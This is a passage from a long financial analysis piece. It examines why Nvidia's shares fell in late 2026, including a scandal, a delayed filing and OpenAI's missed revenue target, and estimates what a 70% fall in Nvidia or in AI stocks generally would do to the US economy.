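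Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, drew the same distinction. He told MarketWatch that the absence of a misstatement "appears to remove the bigger risk" (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026). The delay may partly be due to timing, since Combs reported in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (2026) that Huang's testimony the day before was a factor. Nvidia planned to file within the five-day extension the rules allow.

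Nvidia is re-examining some shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan, including how it accounted for them. This is the part of the notice most likely to affect the accounts, but the notice does not give the value of the shipments.

Nvidia last missed this deadline in September 2006, while reviewing how it had granted stock options to employees. It filed several weeks late, corrected three years of accounts and risked removal from the Nasdaq. Yet that November its shares completed their recovery from the 2002 crash. A late report, or even a restatement, doesn't necessarily hurt a growing company's shares for long, although in 2006 Nvidia did not also face accusations of endangering national security.

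The shares lost another 3.5% in after-hours trading on December 4. *Nvidia Sinks 7% on Delayed 10-Q* (Hanson, 2026) reports that they were down a further 7% on Monday, December 7. That would put them at about $129.

### How much further the shares would have to fall

The shares would have to fall another 61% from $139 to be 70% below their March 19 price, or 48% to be 70% below the October record.

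By December, Nvidia's shares had fallen 42% from their October price. To be down 70%, they would have to fall about another 48% from the December price, because they would go from 58% of the October price to 30% (1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.48). Someone who bought in December would lose almost half their money in that further fall.

Even at its worst, at the November 20 close, Nvidia would have had to fall another 57% to complete the 70% drop Galloway said could happen, counting from the day of the podcast. Counting from the other starting point, it would have had to fall another 42%.

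### Scandal, interest rates or doubts about AI

A fall in Nvidia's shares would support Galloway's reasoning only if doubts about AI revenue caused it. A fall caused by Huang's conduct or rising interest rates would only make Galloway's 70% figure seem more accurate.

AMD's shares help separate these causes because AMD competes directly with Nvidia. Bad news about Nvidia's management should help AMD, while bad news about AI demand or interest rates should hurt both companies.

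| Date | Nvidia | AMD | Other AI shares | S&P 500 | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | −4.3% | +5.9% | Broadcom +5.5% | −0.4% | Rose to 5.10% |
| November 23 | +31.1% | −4.8% (mid-afternoon) | CoreWeave +22.4% | +4.3% | – |
| December 4 | −7.8% | Fell more than 8% | Chip index −6.4% | −1.5% | Fell to 5.01% |

Nvidia's fall on **November 12** looks like a reaction to a company scandal and almost nothing else. Nvidia made up roughly 6% of the S&P 500, so its fall took about 0.26% off the index, which lost only 0.35%. Other companies' shares barely moved on average, and Nvidia's rivals gained. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that customers would switch if another company's chips became better, and that "the demand for the chips is not going down." The cloud company Nebius fell 17% that day, but after its own quarterly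 results.

**The week to November 20** is harder to interpret because almost everything fell. By 24/7 Wall St.'s figures, the S&P 500 closed at about 6,950 on November 20, roughly 8% below its November 12 close. Nvidia's fall accounts for only about 1.5 percentage points of that drop. EconoTimes described a sell-off across AI shares as investors questioned whether the industry's spending could continue while Nvidia looked for a new chief executive.

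This could reflect a fear Nolan describes, that without Huang, Nvidia might stop investing in the smaller companies that depend on its support, or it could reflect a broader doubt about AI itself. The rebound on November 23 fits the narrower fear better. CoreWeave, which Nvidia supports, rose 22%. IREN, which also runs data centers, rose 23%, and the server maker Dell rose 21%. But in the middle of the afternoon, AMD was down 4.8% and Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, was down 6.6%. If investors had simply become more hopeful about AI revenue, they would have had little reason to sell either.

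Huang still doesn't explain everything that happened that week. The S&P 500 rose 4.3% on his return, far more than Nvidia's shares alone could have added, so investors were relieved about more than Nvidia's management, most likely Trump's intervention.

**December 4** was the reverse of November 12. AMD fell slightly more than Nvidia, and the chip designer Arm fell more than 10%. If Nvidia had only matched the chip index, it would have lost about $9.60 a share instead of about $11.70. On this measure, roughly four-fifths of the day's fall was unrelated to Nvidia's late report. The true proportion is a little lower, because Nvidia is part of the index and may have dragged other chip shares down with it.

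Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% after the market closed. That fall is a better measure of the late report's effect, because investors had already known about OpenAI's missed revenue target for hours and the new information was Nvidia's notice.

### Why interest rates explain little of the fall

Nvidia's shares had their highest close to date on October 5, 정 reported, even though American interest rates were very high in 2026 and high rates are a plausible explanation for a fall in any expensive share. The yield on the ten-year Treasury, the usual measure of long-term rates, reached 5.347% during trading that same day, its highest since April 2002.

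Yields then came down while Nvidia's shares fell. The yield was 5.10% on November 12 and 5.01% on December 4, a third of a percentage point below its October peak. By itself, that decline should have made Nvidia's future profits worth slightly more. AMD and Broadcom rose on November 12 even though yields did too, and chip shares slumped on December 4 even though yields eased. AP reported that the homebuilders Lennar and D.R. Horton gained that day as investors looked forward to cheaper mortgages, which is how shares sensitive to interest rates should behave.

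Higher interest rates could still have hurt Nvidia indirectly. Many of its newer customers borrow to buy chips, and data centers that were worth building with loans at 6% may not be at 9%. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December. But higher rates would reduce Nvidia's sales slowly, which can't easily explain why its shares lost 48% in under seven weeks and regained 31% in a day.

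### What December 4 says about AI revenue

OpenAI's missed target is the kind of news that Galloway's argument predicts, and investors took it seriously. Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, lost more than 3%. SoftBank, an early investor, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in a single day in Tokyo. AP noted that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors were worried about AI in particular rather than the whole economy.

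Investors also did not sell every AI-related stock. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, rose more than 4% to a record, its seventh daily gain in a row. Alphabet and Amazon, which sell computing to Anthropic, fell by about 2%. Investors seem to have concluded that OpenAI was losing customers to its competitors, and that this was bad for the companies OpenAI had promised to pay. That is a much narrower claim than Galloway's. If customers had stopped paying for AI altogether, Anthropic's shares should have been among the first to fall.

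Money that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may pay for chips designed by Alphabet or Amazon instead of Nvidia. Nvidia has also guaranteed some of OpenAI's future rent but, as far as its filings show, none of Anthropic's. Nvidia's shares could therefore fall because of OpenAI's troubles even while total AI revenue keeps growing.

### Whether the fall supports Galloway

The timing gives Galloway some support. More than half of the fall between October 6 and December 4 came before Huang apologized, when doubts about AI spending were the most likely cause. The scandal and the week without Huang took another $62 off the share price, but the shares regained $39 of that when he returned. They then lost about $26 by December 4, nearly half of it on a day when chip shares fell together. Doubts about AI therefore probably explain more of the net loss than the scandal does. This judgment rests on only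 a few days, and it would change if most of October's fall happened on October 29 and 30.

But doubts about AI revenue are only half of Galloway's argument. The other half is about jobs, and these price moves are not evidence for or against it. An investor who didn't know Galloway's view of jobs could have sold Nvidia on December 4 because of OpenAI's shortfall alone.

Of the triggers Galloway has named over the years, OpenAI's finances came closest to what happened. He had not named Huang's private life as a trigger. The November falls fit his prediction less well than they fit the warning from critics of Nvidia's financing that too many companies depended on its support. When investors briefly feared losing that support, shares in CoreWeave and its peers fell with Nvidia's, then jumped by a fifth or more when Huang came back.

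## What a 70% fall in Nvidia would do to the economy

In March, Galloway warned that everyone would feel a 70% fall in Nvidia's shares. Whether he is right depends mainly on whether other AI shares fall too. A crash confined to one company, even one worth more than $3 trillion, would do surprisingly little damage to the economy, but a crash in AI shares generally would probably cause a recession.

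### From Nvidia to the whole index

A share's effect on an index is its weight multiplied by its change in price. In early December, Nvidia made up 5.7% of the S&P 500, according to 中财网's *英伟达重挫25%仍绑指数基金 每千元含57元风险几何* (2026), so a further 70% fall would take 4.0% off the index. The same fall would have taken off 6.0% in early October, when Nvidia was near its record and its weight was 8.6%. Nvidia's losses since then have reduced the effect another 70% fall would have on the index.

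By Galloway's figures, a fall in AI companies as a group would be far more serious. Assuming no other share moves, the index loses 20% if companies that make up 40% of it fall by 50%, and 28% if they fall by 70%. He had this larger case in mind in November 2025, when Lichtenberg quoted him as saying of the ten biggest companies, "if they get cut in half, nobody gets out alive."

Nvidia is worth $3.3 trillion and makes up 5.7% of the index, so the whole index is worth about $58 trillion. A 70% fall in Nvidia would destroy about $2.3 trillion of that. The crash in AI shares that Galloway describes would destroy between $11.6 trillion and $16.2 trillion, five to seven times as much.

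### What the rest of the market did in the autumn

Nvidia's swings in November and December partly tested how far its troubles spread. *Beneath the Index*, by the newsletter writer Der Stieg (2026), breaks down each week's change in the S&P 500 by company and sector.

| Week to | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nvidia's own effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 13 | −13% | +2.5% | −1.1 points |
| November 20 | −22.9% | −8.6% | −1.6 points |
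| November 27 | +19.9% | +5.6% | +1.2 points |

The rest of the market seemed little affected in the week Huang resigned. Nvidia lost about an eighth of its value, yet the index rose 2.5%, and Der Stieg found that even the technology sector gained 2.1%. Stocks outside technology also held up on December 4, when AP reported, with an hour of trading left, that Nvidia was down 8.1% but Kroger, a grocer, was up 3.2% and Ulta Beauty was up 5.7%. By early December, Nvidia was down about 25% for the year and the S&P 500 was up about 7%. Large gains at Micron, AMD and Intel had made up for some of Nvidia's losses.

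The week to November 20, when all 11 sectors fell, is the best evidence for Galloway. The index would have lost 6.6% even without technology companies. A version that gives every company the same weight, in which Nvidia hardly counts, also lost 6.6%.

Investors had several other reasons to sell that week. The Federal Reserve published minutes in which officials expected to raise interest rates further, and President Trump threatened penalties for American companies that build data centers abroad. Some investors may also have sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's new ones. Nvidia's fall may therefore not have caused the others. Still, the week shows that a broad loss of confidence can hit grocers and utilities along with chipmakers. The calculation for Nvidia alone leaves out those wider losses.

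### Who owns the shares

Most American families own some shares, but ownership is concentrated among the wealthy. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, 58% of families held shares, including those in retirement accounts. About a third of families in the lower half of incomes held shares, compared with nearly all families in the top tenth. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the wealthiest tenth of households own close to 90% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half own about 1%.

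Many people own Nvidia without having chosen it. About 73 million American households hold mutual funds, and half of those invest in S&P 500 funds, according to 中财网. *Nvidia Just Lost Nearly Half Its Value* (Phillips, 2026) gives the example of a 62-year-old with $1 million in a 401(k), a retirement account in which the employee bears the gains and losses. If the money were in an S&P 500 fund, about $50,000 of it would be in Nvidia. If it were in a fund designed for people retiring around 2030, about $14,000 would be, because such funds also own bonds and foreign shares.

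A 70% fall in Nvidia would therefore cost this saver $35,000 in the first fund and just under $10,000 in the second. Neither loss would ruin a millionaire's retirement, but a 20% to 28% fall in the whole index would cost the saver $200,000 to $280,000 in the first fund, which could well delay retirement.

With a traditional pension, the employer has promised a fixed income, so a crash doesn't reduce the retiree's check. The employer has to cover any shortfall in the pension fund, and if the employer is a state or a city, taxpayers eventually cover it.

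A crash would affect the poorer half of the country mostly through jobs. People who own no shares can still lose work when shareholders spend less, when companies stop building data centers, or when lenders that lost money on AI stop lending to others.

### The estimate that AI drives a third of growth

Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated in February that AI investment and rising technology shares together accounted for about a third of American economic growth in late 2025. Edwards (2026) reported this widely repeated estimate in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*.

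They estimated that capital spending on AI and households' gains on the Magnificent Seven together supplied about 0.7 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in American output over the year to the last quarter of 2025. AI spending supplied about 0.4 points, nearly a fifth of the growth. Households' holdings of the Magnificent Seven gained an estimated $3.8 trillion during the year. If people responded as they had to past gains, this added 0.4 points to growth in consumer spending and 0.3 to growth in output.

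The estimate is sensible but fairly rough. It counts all the gains in Apple and Tesla as AI wealth, and it relies on past spending habits. Moody's Analytics made a lower estimate for 2025, attributing 0.52 of the 2.28 percentage points of growth, or 23%, to AI. The two firms nearly agree about the wealth effect, which Moody's put at 0.34 points, but they disagree about investment, which Moody's put at only 0.18. Chowdhury (2026), in *Macroeconomic Outlook*, put the investment figure for 2026 at 0.17. One possible reason for the gap is that much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't count towards American output.

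A third of growth is also much less than a third of the economy. If AI spending and share prices stopped rising, the economy would still grow, but by about 0.7 percentage points less. They would have to fall a long way to cause a recession.

### Less spending by shareholders

The wealth effect is the change in household spending when the value of what people own rises or falls. Economists usually express it as cents of spending per dollar of wealth. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so Pantheon's 0.4 points comes to about $84 billion, or 2.2 cents for each dollar of the $3.8 trillion gain. In 2021, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that people spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. They based this on how local jobs and pay changed when the market moved, comparing American counties whose residents owned many shares with counties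 whose residents owned few.

| | Loss in market value | Yearly spending lost | Part of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia falls 70% | $2.3 trillion | $51–74 billion | 0.2% |
| AI companies fall 50% | $11.6 trillion | $255–371 billion | 0.8–1.2% |
| AI companies fall 70% | $16.2 trillion | $356–518 billion | 1.1–1.6% |

The table assumes yearly output of $32 trillion and treats American households as the only owners of American stocks. Foreigners own a good part of the market and would bear part of the fall, so the losses in the table are somewhat too large. Spending would decline gradually, over a year or two.

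The effect of Nvidia alone, at 0.2% of output, would be hard to detect in the statistics. It is so small partly because rich shareholders can absorb a loss without changing how they live. But the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending, according to a 2025 estimate by Zandi, the Moody's economist who hosted Galloway. If AI shares lost $16 trillion, the restaurants, airlines and builders that serve those households would lose business, and their employees would be affected too.

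A fall in share prices in November provided a limited test of how consumers might react. Buchanan (2026) reported in *Billionaire Who Bet on CEO’s Comeback Makes Ominous Prediction* that Trump had complained that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the election on November 3. Yet a University of Michigan survey in early December suggested that consumers' mood was still improving. This is weak evidence, because shares had partly recovered by then and households take time to adjust.

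### Less building of data centers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan roughly $730 billion of capital spending in 2026. If they halved that, and if all four divide their spending as Alphabet does, with about 35% going into data centers, they would spend about $128 billion less on construction, cooling and power equipment, equal to 0.4% of American output. The other $237 billion of cuts would fall mostly on imported hardware, and Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of that loss.

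This calculation treats every data center as American and every server as foreign. Neither is quite true, but the first assumption overstates the effect on the American economy and the second understates it. The cut would affect some places far more than others. An electrician in northern Virginia, which has more data centers than any other part of the country, could lose work within months, while people in most towns would notice nothing.

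Data center spending mostly drives Nvidia's share price, rather than the other way round. A lower share price doesn't stop Microsoft from building a data center, but if Microsoft stops building, Nvidia's sales and share price fall. In March, a lower price-earnings ratio alone could have caused a 70% fall while construction continued. A 70% fall from the December price would very likely come with a slump in AI investment, so Galloway's warning has become more accurate since he gave it.

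### Losses on AI debt

If AI disappoints, the companies and investors that lent money for data centers will also lose some of it. On November 26, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Nvidia's support for its own customers is an example of circular financing.

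The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of bonds issued by financially sound companies. The industry, including chipmakers and data center operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects the industry to need to borrow even more in 2027, through riskier loans and private credit funds as well as ordinary bonds.

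The Bank of England's broadest estimate of what the cloud companies could owe is slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This includes debt, leases, guarantees, backup loans and purchase commitments. Most of it is probably safe, because Microsoft and Alphabet can pay their bills from other businesses. If a tenth of it went unpaid, the loss would be about $400 billion, a little over 1% of American output. In April 2009 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses of $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities, when the American economy was less than half its present size.

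The Bank also said that although investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI profits, the effects on other markets had so far been limited and British banks had coped. American officials share the Bank's worries. According to Der Stieg, the Federal Reserve's November minutes included a discussion of fast-growing AI debt, leases that don't appear on balance sheets and circular financing, all of which could amplify losses if AI returns disappointed.

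The Bank thinks AI borrowing is so large that it may be raising interest rates around the world. If the borrowing stopped, governments, homebuyers and other companies might be able to borrow more cheaply, which would offset some of the damage to the economy.

Galloway's crash in AI shares would reduce spending by 0.8% to 1.6% of output, and halving data center investment would take off another 0.4%. The total of 1.2% to 2.0% would roughly stop growth in an economy that normally grows by about 2% a year. Losses on debt and reduced spending by people who lose their jobs would probably be enough to turn this into a recession.

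### Moody's four scenarios

The Moody's economists had modeled this question just before they interviewed Galloway. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper Moody's Analytics linked to when it published the podcast episode, considers four paths for the economy over the next decade. The economists presented the four paths in a February 2026 Moody's Analytics webinar, *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI*.

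| Scenario | Probability | What AI does | Share prices | Output and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy | 45% | Raises productivity, within the historical range | No crash | Growth of 2.6% in 2026 |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | Brings smaller gains than people expected | S&P 500 falls about 25% | Short, shallow recession, then a recovery with few new jobs |
| Job Market Upheaval | 15% or 20% | Spreads fast and replaces workers | High AI share prices prove justified | Large job losses and a recession |
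| Productivity Boon | 15% | Spreads fast and benefits most people | No crash | More jobs created than lost, as in the late 1990s |

The webinar slides give both 15% and 20% for job market upheaval, but the scenarios total 100% only with the 15% figure. *Top economists says companies are close to a 'Cortes moment' on AI* gives Zandi's figures as 20% for the upheaval and 40% for the first scenario, which also bring the total to 100%.

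The two bad scenarios almost exactly match Galloway's two alternatives. In AI Falls Flat, shares crash because AI doesn't deliver. AI companies then struggle to raise money, and some default on their debts. In Job Market Upheaval, AI companies earn enough to support their share prices, but workers lose jobs. Like Galloway, the Moody's economists think the crash is more likely. Based on their figures, if one of the two scenarios happens, there is a 56% to 62% chance that it is the crash.

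But they don't think one of them must happen. They give a combined 55% to 60% chance to the two scenarios in which the economy avoids both, which Galloway's argument doesn't allow for. Galloway said in June that he "absolutely" expected share prices to fall, and Moody's gave that a one in four chance.

Moody's also expects less damage than Galloway does. The 25% fall in the S&P 500 in its scenario is within the 20% to 28% that his arithmetic gives, but in a recession other shares would fall too. If the non-AI 60% of the index lost 10%, AI shares would have to lose only about 48% for the whole index to fall 25%. That loss is just below Galloway's range of 50% to 70%.

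The Moody's charts show both downturns as moderate. Output never falls by more than 2% over a year in either, and unemployment never goes above 7%. In the upheaval scenario, total employment falls by at most 3%, or about 4.8 million jobs, between 2025 and 2027. That is slightly below the 5 to 7 million layoffs Galloway spoke of in June.

Both the scenarios and their probabilities are economists' judgments. AI Falls Flat put the low in share prices no later than the third quarter of 2026, but Nvidia's shares set a record high in the first days of the fourth. The scenarios also predate the summer and autumn, when Nvidia's guarantees grew to $118 billion, so an updated version might well assume larger losses for lenders.

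### Closer to 2000 than to 2008

The last two major American stock market crashes had very different consequences. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the S&P 500 lost about 49%, yet the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months and output fell by less than 1%. Between 2007 and 2009 the index lost about 57%, only slightly more, but output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

The difference was mostly debt. When a share that someone bought with savings becomes worthless, the owner is poorer but nobody else loses money. In 2008 the losses were on mortgages, and the banks that held them had borrowed nearly all the money they lent. A bank with $100 of loans might have had $4 of its own. If it lost $5 on those loans, it was insolvent. To save cash, even banks that survived stopped lending to sound businesses, which is how losses on American mortgages led to factory workers in Germany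 losing their jobs.

An AI crash would look more like the dot-com crash of 2000. The biggest spenders are very profitable companies that have paid for most of their data centers from their own earnings, so shareholders would take most of the losses. The dot-com years also had vendor financing and badly indebted telecom companies, but the banks survived even WorldCom's 2002 bankruptcy, the largest in American history at the time.

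The stock market is much larger relative to the economy now, though. The S&P 500 is worth about 1.8 times a year's American output, compared with about 1.2 times in 2000. The dot-com crash cost shareholders nearly 60% of a year's output and led to a mild recession. Even a 28% fall today, the top of Galloway's range, would cost them slightly less, about 50%.

The dot-com comparison is a little too comforting. Those losses were spread over two and a half years, and rising house prices helped families keep spending. The recession was also harder on workers than on the economy as a whole. Unemployment rose from about 4% to 6.3%, and the number of jobs didn't return to its old peak until early 2005. In AI Falls Flat, Moody's expects jobs to recover at a similarly slow pace.

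The Federal Reserve also helped in 2001 by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In December 2026 it expected to raise rates because inflation was too high. Jim Mellon, a British investor who warned in November that the S&P 500 could fall by as much as 33%, thought higher rates and scarce capital would make circular financing harder to sustain. But Fed officials named demand from AI as one of the risks that could push inflation up, so a collapse in AI spending would make it easier for them to cut rates.

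The growing share of the AI boom that runs on borrowed money could make a crash resemble 2008. Lenders to private credit funds, data center developers and smaller cloud companies have much less protection than Microsoft's bondholders. If banks have lent heavily to those funds, a modest loss on data centers could again cause a credit shortage across the economy. In 2007 few people knew which banks held the bad mortgages. The Bank of England has complained that AI financing is opaque, so outsiders can't easily tell who would bear these losses either.
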